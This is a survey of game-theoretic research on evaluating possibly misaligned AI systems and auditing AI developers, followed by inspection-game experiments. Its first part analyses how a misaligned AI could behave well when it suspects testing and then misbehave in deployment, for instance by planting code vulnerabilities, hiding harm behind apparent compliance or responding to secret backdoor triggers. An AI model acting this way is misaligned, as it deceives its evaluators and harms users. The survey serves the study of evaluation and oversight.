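Chen and two colleagues assume, as the worst case for the evaluator, that a misaligned system would rather not be deployed than behave well in deployment. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025), which all three also co-wrote, uses a different assumption in its main example. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant before using it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant gains 1 each time it writes insecure code in deployment, and 0 from writing secure code or not being deployed.

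Let *u* be what compliant deployment is worth to the system when misbehaving is worth 1. The best rate of good behaviour is then

γ = (*N* / (*N* + 1)) × 1/(1 − *u*), or 1 if this exceeds 1.

Chen and colleagues' main model corresponds to *u* = −1/*R*, so when *R* = 1, the system's loss from complying equals its gain from misbehaving. The number of real tasks does not appear in the formula because it scales the system's payoff without changing the trade-off.

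| Value of compliance, *u* | Behaves well in each task (10 tests) | Passes 10 tests | Passes 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 45% | 0.04% | practically never |
| −0.1 | 83% | 15% | practically never |
| −0.01 | 90% | 35% | 0.002% |
| 0 | 91% | 39% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 64% | always |
| 1/11 or more | 100% | always | always |

With 10 tests, a misaligned system may almost never pass or always pass, depending on a payoff that the evaluator cannot observe. The last row is reassuring because a system that values compliant deployment more than 1/11 as much as misbehaviour behaves well every time rather than risk losing that deployment. For any positive *u*, the system behaves well every time if the evaluator runs at least 1/*u* − 1 tests. Chen and colleagues prove that the evaluator can then get the full payoff *G* from both types, with or without commitment.

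At *u* = 0 the pass rate never falls below about 37%, no matter how many tests there are, but the system misbehaves less when there are more tests. In the example of Kovařík and colleagues, an assistant that passes 1,000 tests later plants about 10 vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses. To reduce that to one vulnerability, the company would need about as many tests as there will be uses.

The same example shows that a safety argument can depend heavily on assuming that the system does not respond to incentives. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in 1% of tasks whatever the incentives, a perfect record in 1,000 tests would reduce the probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 0.005%. If it instead chooses its own rate and *u* = 0, the probability after the same record is still 27%.

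The models do not establish which value of *u* is realistic. A system that wanted to insert a back door and was otherwise indifferent to its work would have a *u* near zero. A system that wanted its users to fail would have a negative *u*, and one that gained something, such as influence, from being used would have a positive *u*.

### When real tasks give themselves away

Real tasks may contain cues that tests lack. A deployed assistant might see a payment clear, or read news from after the date of any test. Kovařík and colleagues discuss a version of the model, solved by Chen and colleagues, in which each task either reveals with certainty whether the system is being tested or deployed, or gives no information about it. A misaligned system behaves well when it is sure it is being tested and misbehaves when it is sure it is deployed, so it only has to choose how to act when it is unsure.

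Suppose *R* = 1, the system can never tell that a test is a test, and it recognizes a real task as real with probability *x* = 0.6. The evaluator deploys the system after a perfect record.

| Tests | Misaligned system passes all | Misbehaves once deployed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 2 | 69% | 67% |
| 3 | 82% | 62.5% |
| 4 or more | 100% | 60% |

Each of the first few tests makes a misaligned system more likely to pass. The system expects a clear sign when a task is real, so it infers that a task without one is probably a test, and this inference becomes safer as the number of tests grows. From the fourth test on, both types have the same perfect record, so the evaluator learns nothing from further tests. With *G* = 0.5, the evaluator's average loss from a misaligned system is 0.39 after one test, 0.35 after two and 0.40 after four or more, so the third and fourth tests do harm and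 later ones make no difference. Testing still improves the system's behavior somewhat, because it behaves well in the 40% of real tasks that look like tests.

If the system misbehaves only when it is sure a task is real, deployment is worth *xR* − (1 − *x*) to it. This is positive if *x* is above 1/(*R* + 1), and that strategy is then its best one if there are enough tests. Screening therefore works in this version only if the system can recognize less than 1/(*R* + 1) of real tasks with certainty, which is half of them for *R* = 1. The limit is much lower for a system that merely gets nothing from complying (*u* = 0). If such a system can recognize 1% of real tasks, it passes 10 tests 43% of the time and passes every test once there are 99 or more.

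Under Proposition 3, screening works again if every cue the system might see in deployment also appears in tests, with a probability that stays above some fixed level however many tests there are. If a misaligned system behaved well more often than *R*/(*R* + 1) after every cue, it would lose by being deployed. So there must be at least one cue after which it behaves well no more often than that, and a long series of tests will show it that cue many times. The proposition assumes commitment but allows the cues to be informative. Suppose the system reads its situation correctly nine times in ten, both in tests and in deployment. With *R* = 1, it passes 10 tests 35% of the time, compared with 0.04% if it had no cues, but it passes 100 tests only 0.1% of the time.

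An evaluator can therefore tolerate a system that often suspects a test, provided it also suspects tests when the task is real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly notes that if tests and deployment use the same tasks, any suspicion caused by the tasks themselves will occur in both. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) suggests that this may be partly achievable, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness in simulated deployments at rates within 2.6 times those in real use. But in the theory, the danger comes from tasks the model can be sure are real, and an average rate of suspicion could hide a small share of such tasks.

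Finding a rare cue may also take more tests than the evaluator can run. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that if a cue appears in a share ε of randomly drawn tests, an evaluator needs ln(1/η)/ε tests to encounter it with probability 1 − η. If the cue appears in one test per thousand, a 95% chance of encountering it requires about 3,000 tests. Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, somebody with a secret key can trigger unsafe behaviour that no evaluator without the key could feasibly find. The key is a cue that the evaluator cannot feasibly include in the tests, so the condition in Proposition 3 fails by design.

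Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, concludes more generally that if a system can adapt its behaviour to signs of a test, passing a finite set of tests shows only that it complies when tested. This is consistent with Proposition 3, which covers the case where tests and deployment share cues and the number of tests grows without limit.

### Limiting what the system can do

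The evaluator could instead accept that it will never learn the type, and restrict what a misaligned system could do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who uses an AI to choose which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. An aligned AI tries to maximise the total, and a misaligned AI tries to minimise it. The designer sets the share of patients treated, which is easy to check afterwards, and limits how much the AI's data can reveal about who would benefit.

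In the example, treatment would succeed for 4/9 of patients, and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8.

| | Treat 4/9 of patients, unrestricted data | Treat 1/6 of patients, restricted data |
|---|---|---|
| Best case (aligned AI) | 4/9 | 1/6 |
| Worst case (misaligned AI) | −4/9 | −1/18 |
| Weighted payoff | −1/9 | 1/36 |

With unrestricted data, the designer would do better to treat nobody, for a payoff of 0. With the restricted data, the AI can identify patients who are certain to benefit but cannot single out any group whose chance of success is below 1/3. A misaligned AI that picks the patients it expects to benefit least therefore still treats one successfully for every two failures.

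Limiting only the number of patients would not have helped. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unrestricted data, every unit of gain in the best case comes with a unit of loss in the worst case. A lopsided restriction on the data improves this tradeoff. The AI should be free to learn who would clearly benefit but not who would clearly be harmed where treatment usually fails, and the reverse where treatment usually succeeds.

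They also find that a designer who becomes more cautious should first stop relying on the AI for groups whose success rate is far from one half. If only a tenth of patients would benefit, no restriction can guarantee a success rate above a tenth among those the AI selects, so the average loss per treatment could be as high as 0.8. If 4/9 of patients would benefit, a strict enough restriction can limit this loss to 1/9.

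In the original version, *Friend or Foe* (2025), the AI reported how patient data related to treatment success. The revision shows that treating patients based on such a report is never better for the designer than setting a quota, because a misaligned AI could also manipulate how many patients receive treatment.

Unlike tests, these limits work even if the AI knows exactly when its choices are real. But they also lower the best case, from 4/9 to 1/6 in the example, and the designer has to know how much the data could reveal to an AI that may find patterns no human has noticed. The designer also learns nothing about the AI's type. Fudenberg and Liang leave to later work a version in which the designer watches the results over time and updates its beliefs.

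### Two types, fixed goals and recognisable harm

Real systems probably do not divide into the perfectly aligned and the perfectly opposed. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) treats delegation as a choice under uncertainty about an agent's values, accuracy and reach, so a somewhat misaligned system can still be worth using. Degrees of misalignment weaken the theory of testing less than one might expect. If tasks give no clue about whether they are tests, 1,000 tests catch nearly every system with a *u* of −0.01 or below and perfectly discipline every system with a *u* above 0.001. Only systems in the narrow band between these values are likely to pass and then misbehave.

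The assumption that aligned systems never fail is more troublesome. An aligned system that makes an innocent mistake in 1% of tasks would pass all of 100 tests only 37% of the time, and would almost never pass all of 1,000. An evaluator who wants to deploy such systems must allow some failures, and a misaligned system can then misbehave at the permitted rate. Testing then disciplines misaligned systems instead of screening them out, which is worthwhile only if the evaluator can accept that rate of deliberate harm.

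Both testing models also assume that the system has fixed goals and correctly understands the evaluator's policy. Kovařík and colleagues stress that this requires no desires or consciousness, because training may select systems that act as if they reasoned this way. But developers often retrain a system that fails and test it again. Chen and colleagues note that a misaligned system might be less disciplined if it expected a successor with similar preferences to be deployed in its place, since it would then lose less by refusing.

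The most doubtful assumption is that the evaluator recognises harm. More tests can make up for chance errors, but not for harm that evaluators never recognise. If a test detects misbehaviour with probability *d* = 0.5 instead of 1, a misaligned system with *R* = 1 passes 10 tests 2.2% of the time instead of 0.04%, and doubling the number of tests reduces this to 0.1%. To model unrecognised harm, Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, "pretend", which looks exactly like compliance but serves the misaligned system better. Suppose pretending is worth 0.2 to the system and open misbehaviour 1. With 10 tests, the system will pretend every time, because 0.2 is above the threshold of 1/11. It then passes all the tests and does hidden harm in every real task, under the same incentive that made it comply every time when it could not pretend.

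Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme suits only tasks that evaluators can simulate and judge, and only when the system cares about the outcome in deployment but not in testing. A proof of a mathematical conjecture is easy to judge, but long projects with large economic value may be hard both to judge and to simulate convincingly. Those projects are also where developers would most like to use a system they cannot fully check.

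## Models of auditing AI developers with private information

A regulator can fine an AI company or revoke its licence, sanctions that an evaluator lacks against an AI system. But the company knows more than the regulator about its private test results, where its models fail, and how much it has spent on making them safe. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) keeps the AI system as the strategic player and finds that the paradox about fines also holds in that setting. In other recent game-theoretic models, the company is the regulated party.

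### Tests that a developer cannot predict

Developers train their AI models to score well on published tests, which leave out much that matters to the public, such as less common languages and unfamiliar safety risks. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask how an evaluator could get a developer to train for tasks the evaluator does not know about. In their model, each side knows only some of the tasks that matter, and the developer does not know which ones the evaluator knows. The evaluator first announces how it will pick and score tasks. The developer then trains an AI model, and the evaluator picks the tasks, possibly at random.

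If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to train for any others. If the evaluator instead secretly draws one task from its stock, the developer trains for every task it thinks the stock might contain, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is.

An example simplified from simulations by Truong and colleagues shows how much this can achieve. Suppose four skills matter equally, but the evaluator has tasks for only the first two. The developer can choose any four scores whose squares add up to at most 1, so improving one skill means doing worse on others. At first the developer thinks all four skills are equally likely to be tested, and is as confident of this as if it had seen one task for each. The evaluator splits its tasks evenly between the first two skills and publishes them after use.

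| | Score on each tested skill | Score on each untested skill | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret draw, nothing revealed yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Secret draw, 4 tasks revealed | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Secret draw, 16 tasks revealed | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Published list | 0.71 | 0 | 0.35 |

Secrecy gives the best possible result at first, but the advantage shrinks as the developer learns what the evaluator tests. A test with more tasks gives a less noisy score but reveals more. Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the number of tasks per round that best balances the two. If there are 400 tasks, scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the evaluator corrects a tenth of its coverage each round, the formula gives about two tasks, and few customers would trust a ranking based on so few. The formula also gives a unit of noise the same weight as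 a unit of lost performance, which is an arbitrary choice.

The proposed remedy is for the evaluator to keep finding what it has missed, for instance through complaints from users. A simulation tested this with the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, reduced to eight skills, four of them unknown to the evaluator. Without corrections, the developer's training kept drifting further from what society needed. When the evaluator corrected 10% or 20% of its coverage each round, the drift peaked and then declined. The developers were simulated, however, and real evaluators may not keep up. HELM, a public collection of tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

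The main weakness is that secrecy helps only if the developer overestimates the evaluator. If the developer in the example knew that the evaluator had tasks for only two skills, secrecy would achieve no more than a published list. Like the tax authority in the model that Caballé and Panadés criticised, the evaluator would be relying on a mistake that may not last. The formal guarantee is also loose. It limits society's loss to four times the largest possible difference in score on any task, multiplied by the share of probability on which the developer's beliefs and society's needs disagree. The loss can never exceed that largest difference anyway, so the guarantee is informative only if that share is below a quarter.

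### Licences that only compliant developers want

A regulator could also try to design licences so that a developer's choice of whether to enter the market reveals its type. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) model a regulator that first offers a menu of licences. Each licence sets how much a developer may earn for each possible test result, up to a cap. The developer knows how likely its system is to produce each result, while the regulator sees only the results. Before the results are drawn, the developer decides whether to pay an entry fee and which licence to take. Ideally, every compliant developer could expect to earn more than the entry fee from at least one licence, and no non-compliant developer could.

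Suppose a diagnostic system must be right for more than 70% of men and more than 70% of women. Model A is right for 90% of men and 60% of women, and model B the reverse, so both fail. If the developer flips a coin for each patient to choose between them, the combined system is right for 75% of each group and meets the standard, though neither model has improved.

Suppose the entry fee is 15 and the licence depends on the result for one patient. A developer that flips a coin to choose between models A and B then expects to earn the average of what developers with only A or only B would expect. If that average is 16, a developer with only one of the models would also expect at least 16 and would enter. The regulator therefore has to either admit a failing model or exclude the coin-flipping developer, which meets the standard.

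Singh and colleagues prove that the ideal outcome is possible exactly when every mixture of non-compliant systems, and the limit of any sequence of them, is also non-compliant. They call such a set a credal set, a term from the theory of imprecise probability. Standards for the worst-served group usually fail this condition, as do many rules on fairness between subgroups. Most checklists also fail it, even if each item would be enforceable alone, because mixing a system that fails one item with one that fails another may produce a system that passes both.

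A rule about average accuracy satisfies the condition. If the standard required average accuracy above 75% across the two groups, then A, B and the coin-flipper would all fail. But a model that was right for every man and only 55% of women would pass, so the regulator would lose the protection the original rule was meant to give. The alternative is to forbid all mixtures of failing systems, which excludes some developers that comply.

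In one simulation, Singh and colleagues prohibited three distributions over three outcomes, each giving two outcomes a 35% probability and the third 30%. A developer that mixed the three distributions equally produced each outcome a third of the time. A regulator that compared the evidence with each prohibited distribution separately licensed the developer, while one that also considered mixtures did not.

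Whether mixing is evasion depends on the purpose of the rule. Every patient of the coin-flipping developer has a 75% chance of a correct diagnosis, which may be what a patient in the worse-served group cares about. A long test record also makes the problem less severe. Suppose the regulator tests 500 men and 500 women and lets a developer earn 250 if its system is right for at least 74% of each group, and nothing otherwise. A developer at or below 70% in either group then expects to earn at most about 7, which is less than the fee, while the coin-flipper expects about 128 and enters. The remaining drawback is that compliant developers close to the line stay out. One that is right for 71% of each group, for example, expects only 1.5.

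This approach also assumes that the developer is certain how its system will perform and that the system behaves in tests as it does with customers.

### Effort goes where the audit can see

The licence model takes a developer's system as given, but an audit also affects which problems a developer fixes. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies an audit that must protect the people whose records it uses. Differential privacy does this by adding noise, the only random element in the model, to the statistics that the auditor sees, and a fixed privacy budget limits their total accuracy. The auditor first announces how it will divide accuracy and follow-up investigations among several harms. The developer, which knows its harms and the cost of reducing them, then decides where to direct its effort.

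A worked example has three harms of equal size, but society considers the first harm three times as important as each of the other two. The auditor can treat all three alike or concentrate on the first.

| | Equal attention | Attention to the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| First harm remaining | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Each other harm remaining | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Total harm, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |
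| Weighted harm the audit observes poorly | 3.31 | 2.74 |

The developer follows the auditor's attention, so the first harm falls and the other two rise. Burnat and Davidson design audits to minimise the measure in the last row, which falls by 17%. Total harm falls by only 5%, so most of the gain comes from observing harm better, not preventing it. In their simulations, an auditor that anticipated the developer's response reduced the last-row measure more than one that divided its attention equally, by 5–14% when all harms were equally important and by 20–44% when they were not.

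Burnat and Davidson prove that strategic behaviour makes matters worse in this model when one of two otherwise identical harms is less visible, under conditions that include the less visible harm counting at least as much in their measure. In other cases it may not, because the developer may happen to shift its effort towards what society values most. Their method requires the auditor to know the size of each harm and what it would cost the developer to reduce it, so the developer's type is known and only its effort is hidden. They formulate a version for unknown types but leave its guarantees to later work.

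Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) explicitly make the same assumption in *Governing AI Forgetting*. When people ask a company to delete their data, the company should also remove that data's influence from its trained models, a process called machine unlearning. Thorough unlearning makes a model less accurate. In their main version, the company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn while the auditor chooses how many inspections to make, and neither sees the other's choice. Each inspection may miss a violation by chance. The auditor is assumed to know what share of the data people want deleted and how much unlearning would damage the model, so it is uncertain only about what the company did.

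Lin and colleagues' model has no private information about the company's type, which lets them prove that it has exactly one equilibrium. In their model, an auditor may inspect less when people request more deletions. More requests make unlearning more costly, so the company does it less thoroughly, which makes violations easier to find. The equilibrium below uses a fine of 20, an inspection cost of 1 and their estimate of the damage from unlearning.

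| Share of data to delete | Inspections | Chance of finding a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.2 | 40% |
| 5% | 7.4 | 64% |
| 20% | 7.2 | 71% |

The fall from 7.4 to 7.2 is real but too small to guide policy. The damage estimate comes from a 7,850-parameter model that recognises handwritten digits, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the quantities needed for the estimate are hard to obtain in practice. For a large commercial model, a regulator would probably have to get them from the developer, who could gain by exaggerating the damage.

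They also compare secret inspection plans with announced ones. As in other models with commitment, the auditor does better by announcing its plan. But if it cares mainly about fines and costs, it announces fewer inspections than it would make in secret, and the company unlearns less thoroughly. This is consistent with the case for secret tests, because the evaluator in the model of Truong and colleagues also announces its rule in advance and hides only which tasks it has and which it will draw.

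### Paying private auditors

All these models assume an auditor that does its job. Governments may instead rely on private auditors whose competence they cannot judge. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) models 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Auditors move first and choose whether to invest in good tools, which detect an unsafe company 60% of the time. Without these tools, they detect nothing. Companies can see whether their auditor has invested before they decide whether to be safe, but the government cannot see this.

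Investing costs an auditor 1, and the government has 1.2 to offer. It could pay this as a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Or it could pay every auditor in advance and take the money back from any who miss an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call this second scheme a vigilant incentive. An auditor's average payoff then depends on how companies behave.

| Companies are | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Vigilant: good auditor | Vigilant: poor auditor |
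|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The middle row matters most because it describes companies that respond to the quality of their auditor. A good auditor deters these companies from committing violations, so it finds nothing, earns no bounty and loses the 1 it invested. A larger bounty would not help. The vigilant payment rewards the good auditor for deterring violations, and any payment above 1 makes the investment worthwhile.

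Bova and colleagues use evolutionary game theory rather than assuming that anyone works out this equilibrium. In their model, auditors and companies tend to copy more successful peers and occasionally try something at random, and they calculate how often each combination of behaviour occurs in the long run. Practically no auditors invest under bounties, while many, though not all, invest under vigilant payments. Once companies are always safe, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, so auditors become complacent and unsafe companies can return. Good auditors also earn less than poor ones if every company is unsafe, which slows improvement. A payment above about 2.8 would solve that, but auditors would then also slow down companies in markets where the risk is too low to justify it.

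The case against bounties depends on companies knowing how good their auditor is. In the plant example, where no plant knows whether it will be audited, a larger bounty reduced false declarations. The same would happen here if companies could not tell good auditors from poor ones. A good auditor would then recover its investment as long as the bounty times 0.6 times the share of companies that are unsafe was at least 1. A bounty of 5 would keep that share at a third, and a bounty of 50 would keep it at about 3%. Companies that work closely with their auditors can probably judge them well, but a regulator could make this harder by assigning auditors at random.

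Vigilant payments depend on the government discovering what auditors miss. If it discovers only one failure in five, a poor auditor keeps its payment four times in five, and the payment must exceed 5 instead of 1 to make investment worthwhile. Some failures of AI systems become public quickly, but a hidden flaw may cause no visible incident for years. The model also leaves out what companies pay their auditors, which field experiments in other industries have tested.

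### Developers that do not know their own system

In each model, the regulated company responds to incentives and knows at least as much about its own system as the auditor does. The developer that Truong and colleagues describe comes closest to an exception, since it may be unaware of some tasks and must estimate performance from a limited sample. None of the models covers a developer that does not know whether its system is dangerous and must decide whether to find out. This gap is serious for AI because a developer may be unable to tell whether its own system is misaligned.

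In the running example, the safeguard again costs 30, an exposed false declaration costs 50, and the inspector audits 60% of "safe" declarations. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its system is hazardous. If it declares "safe" without testing, it loses 0.5 × 0.6 × 50 = 15 on average. If it tests first and installs the safeguard only when necessary, it loses an average of 0.5 × 30 = 15 plus the cost of the test, so it has no reason to pay for one.

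Auditing 80% of declarations would make a test worth up to 5 to the developer, and auditing all of them would make it worth up to 10. If the chance of a hazard were only 10%, even auditing every declaration would make the test worth no more than 2. So developers have the least reason to look for dangers they consider unlikely, however severe the harm to others would be.

Fines that depend on what the developer knew would make this worse. Suppose the inspector fines only deliberate lies, so that a developer caught in an honest mistake just has to install the safeguard. Declaring "safe" without a test then costs at most 15, even if the inspector audits everyone, and no audit rate gives the developer a reason to test.

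Das and colleagues leave small groups of regulated parties and unreliable verification to future work, and a regulator of the few leading AI developers faces both. Developers that use similar training methods may also share an undiscovered flaw, as plants with the same supplier may.

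## Laboratory experiments on inspection and bluffing

Each equilibrium so far gives exact rates of cheating and auditing, provided both sides understand the game and each other's payoffs. People in laboratory experiments follow these rates only loosely, and many of their deviations are systematic.

### Theft under a light and a heavy penalty

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the paradox about fines on 196 people, some of whom could steal from each other while the rest could inspect them. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, give the details of what is apparently the same experiment, since the design and number of people match.

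Participants at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz, so thieves took something the victim had worked for. They then played 30 rounds in groups of two citizens and two inspectors, and the computer formed new groups each round. A citizen who stole gained 5 points, and the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one citizen and could pay 5 points to check for a theft, and earned 10 points if they found one. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

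An inspector breaks even by checking if citizens steal half the time, whatever the penalty. A citizen breaks even by stealing if inspectors check 5/6 of the time under the light penalty and 5/25 of the time under the heavy one. The observed columns below show the range for the middle half of the rounds.

| | Equilibrium | Observed, light penalty first | Observed, heavy penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
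| Theft, light penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, heavy penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, light penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, heavy penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The heavy penalty reduced inspection, as Tsebelis would predict, but much less than the equilibrium requires. It also reduced theft, which should not have changed in equilibrium.

The citizens responded sensibly to how often the inspectors checked. Under the light penalty, inspectors checked 55% of the time, and citizens gained an average of 1.7 points per theft. Under the heavy penalty, inspectors checked 40% of the time, and citizens lost an average of 5 points per theft. A moral objection to stealing could not explain the result if play were otherwise in equilibrium. It would reduce what citizens gain from theft, and in a mixed equilibrium that changes only the inspection rate, not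 the theft rate.

Inspectors moved closer to equilibrium with experience, but citizens did not. Judging by the midpoints of the ranges, inspectors checked about 52% of the time under the light penalty and 49% under the heavy one in the first 15 rounds, and 59% and 36% in the last 15. Over the same period, the gap in theft between the two penalties grew from about 12 percentage points to 28. Rauhut found that people learn slowly in this game, so 30 rounds may have been too few. Players in the later rounds had also just seen the penalty change, which may have exaggerated their reaction.

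### Why players respond to their own payoffs

In a mixed equilibrium, a change in one side's payoffs affects only the other side's behaviour. The theft experiment contradicts this prediction for citizens, and a later experiment contradicts it for inspectors. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, raised the reward for catching a thief in a similar game with 200 people. Theft fell, as the equilibrium predicts, but inspectors also checked more often, although the equilibrium predicts no change in their behaviour.

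Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, can account for both results. Players in this model choose the better action more often than the worse one, but not always, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In its usual form, the probability that a citizen steals is

1 / (1 + e^(−λΔ)),

where Δ is the average gain from stealing instead of abstaining, and λ measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. At λ = 0 they toss a coin, and as λ grows, play in this game approaches the ordinary mixed equilibrium. An inspector's choice follows the same formula. Each side's gain depends on how often the other side really steals or inspects, mistakes included, so the two rates have to be solved together.

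A higher penalty must reduce theft. If theft stayed the same, inspectors would have no reason to change their inspection rate, so stealing would be less attractive and citizens who respond to payoffs would steal less. As theft falls, inspectors check less often because they find fewer thieves, which limits the fall in theft but doesn't cancel it. By the same reasoning, a higher reward for inspectors must increase inspection and reduce theft.

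With λ = 0.1 per point, the model predicts that the heavy penalty reduces theft from 55% to 34% and inspection from 51% to 46%. In the experiment, theft also fell by about 20 percentage points, but inspection fell by 10 to 17. Doubling λ brings the predicted fall in inspection to 15 percentage points, which is within the observed range, but makes the predicted fall in theft too large, from 59% to 28%. With the same noise level for everyone, the model therefore correctly predicts that both rates fall, but not the size of both falls.

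Rauhut and Junker explain the data with a different kind of noise. They simulated players who estimate the other side's behaviour from their own past rounds, and added randomness either to these estimates or to the whole decision. The simulation resembled the experiment when the whole decision was about half random. They conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. They acknowledge that their results depend on the kind of randomness they chose, which may differ from that in real players' decisions.

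### Fines and bonuses

An inspector could also reward compliance, but in theory this increases violations if the inspector pays the reward, because auditing a compliant party becomes more expensive. Suppose the inspector in the two-by-two game pays a bonus of 10 to every firm that passes an audit. The inspector is then indifferent between auditing and not auditing only if the firm violates one time in three, up from one in five.

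Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, tested fines and bonuses in an inspection game. A worker chose high or low effort, and an employer could pay to find out which. The standard prediction was that fines for low effort would improve compliance and bonuses for high effort would reduce it. Fines did deter low effort. Their briefing *Bankers, beware* reports that bonuses did not make people work harder, and that workers and employers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. Employers gained from fines, while workers earned less than without them.

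Bonuses may achieve little because players make noisy best responses. A bonus gives the worker a direct reason to comply, but it also makes the employer less willing to inspect, and the two effects can roughly cancel out. Regulators who want to reward safe firms face the same problem if the rewards come out of their audit budget.

### Reports that trigger audits

When regulated parties have private types, an inspector can base audits on what they report. Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993) compared such rules with random audits in a tax experiment. Rules that responded to taxpayers' reports produced far more compliance than random audits, even when the random audit rate was 50%. A cut-off rule, which selects low reports for audit, worked best. But it required many audits, so some of its advantage may have come from auditing more rather than from better choices of whom to audit.

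Kamijo, Masuda and Uemura (2017), in *Who is audited?*, made the comparison fairer by giving every rule the same expected number of audits in equilibrium. They recruited 140 Japanese students to play 20 rounds in groups of four. Each player privately received an income between 0 and 1,000 yen, with every amount equally likely, and reported some or all of it. The tax was 20% of reported income. A player found hiding income paid three times the tax on the hidden amount, so hiding income pays if the chance of an audit is below one third. The rules were as follows:

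- Under the random rule, the computer audited one player in four. The prediction was that everyone would report zero.
- Under the optimal cut-off rule, it audited reports below 750 with probability one third. Players with up to 750 should report truthfully, and richer players should report 750.
- Under the stricter cut-off rule, it audited reports below 500 with probability one half. The prediction was the same, but with 500 in place of 750.
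- Under the lowest-report rule, it audited whoever reported the least. Players with less than about 306 should tell the truth, and richer players should hide some income.

Under the random rule, players reported 51% of their income on average, although the prediction was zero. The optimal cut-off should have produced reports averaging about 97% of income, but no income group averaged more than 80% under any rule. Kamijo and colleagues note that a fixed share of honest players could explain the over-reporting under the random rule but not the under-reporting under the cut-off. Random mistakes could explain both, because they can only raise the average when the best report is zero and only lower it when the best report is the full income. A player who chose reports at random would declare half of their income on average, close to the 51% observed. But random mistakes cannot explain all the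 results, since under every other rule individual players' averages were most often close to the prediction.

Under the optimal cut-off, players with incomes up to 750 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, like a hazardous plant that faces an audit rate of exactly 60%. These players told the truth in only 37% of their reports. Under the stricter cut-off, players with incomes up to 500 had a clear reason to tell the truth, and did so in 52% of their reports. An inspector who announces an audit policy should therefore set the audit rate well above the break-even rate.

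After adjusting for attitudes to tax and other differences between players, Kamijo and colleagues found that the lowest-report rule produced more compliance than the optimal cut-off and about as much as the stricter one, although it should have done worse than both. The raw averages for the three rules did not differ significantly. The lowest-report rule has a practical advantage, because the tax authority does not have to set a threshold, which requires knowing how incomes are distributed. But it worked less well on players with high incomes, who could expect somebody else to report less.

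In 2004, James Alm and Michael McKee studied a related rule, under which the chance of an audit depends on how far a report falls below the group's average. All their players had the same income and knew it, so no one had a private type. Players can defeat this rule by coordinating, because no report stands out if everyone hides the same amount. The most effective rule Alm and McKee tried combined this one with some random audits, presumably because even perfectly coordinated cheats then risked an audit.

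### Hidden income and a limited number of audits

Tan and Yim (2011), in *Can Strategic Uncertainty Help Deter Tax Evasion?*, based their experiment on the game of Graetz and colleagues, with a computer as auditor. In groups of eight, 192 students at Tilburg University played 30 rounds. Each player received either €25 and owed €12.50 in tax, or €10 and owed €2.50. A high-income player who reported the low income kept €22.50 if not audited and €2.50 if audited, while one who reported honestly kept €12.50. Lying therefore paid more on average if the chance of an audit was below one half.

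The computer either audited each low report with probability 0.4 or audited at most two low reports per group. Tan and Yim tested the two-audit limit with two different shares of high incomes.

| Audit rule | Chance of a high income | Predicted share of high-income players who lie | Observed, all rounds | Observed, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each low report with probability 0.4 | 50% | 100% | 61% | 58% |
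| At most two low reports | 50% | 100% | 57% | 53% |
| At most two low reports | 90% | 0%, 43% or 100% | 34% | 26% |

The last row has several equilibria for the same reason as a limited audit budget among the plants. If all eight players lie, each has a one in four chance of an audit. If nobody else lies, few others report a low income, so a single liar faces an audit about 95% of the time. Players moved towards the honest equilibrium, although each would have earned €5 more on average if everybody had received a high income and lied. Lying is riskier for anyone unsure what the others will do, so a fixed number of audits may be more effective than its worst equilibrium suggests. But firms in the same trade association can coordinate more easily than eight strangers who cannot talk to each other.

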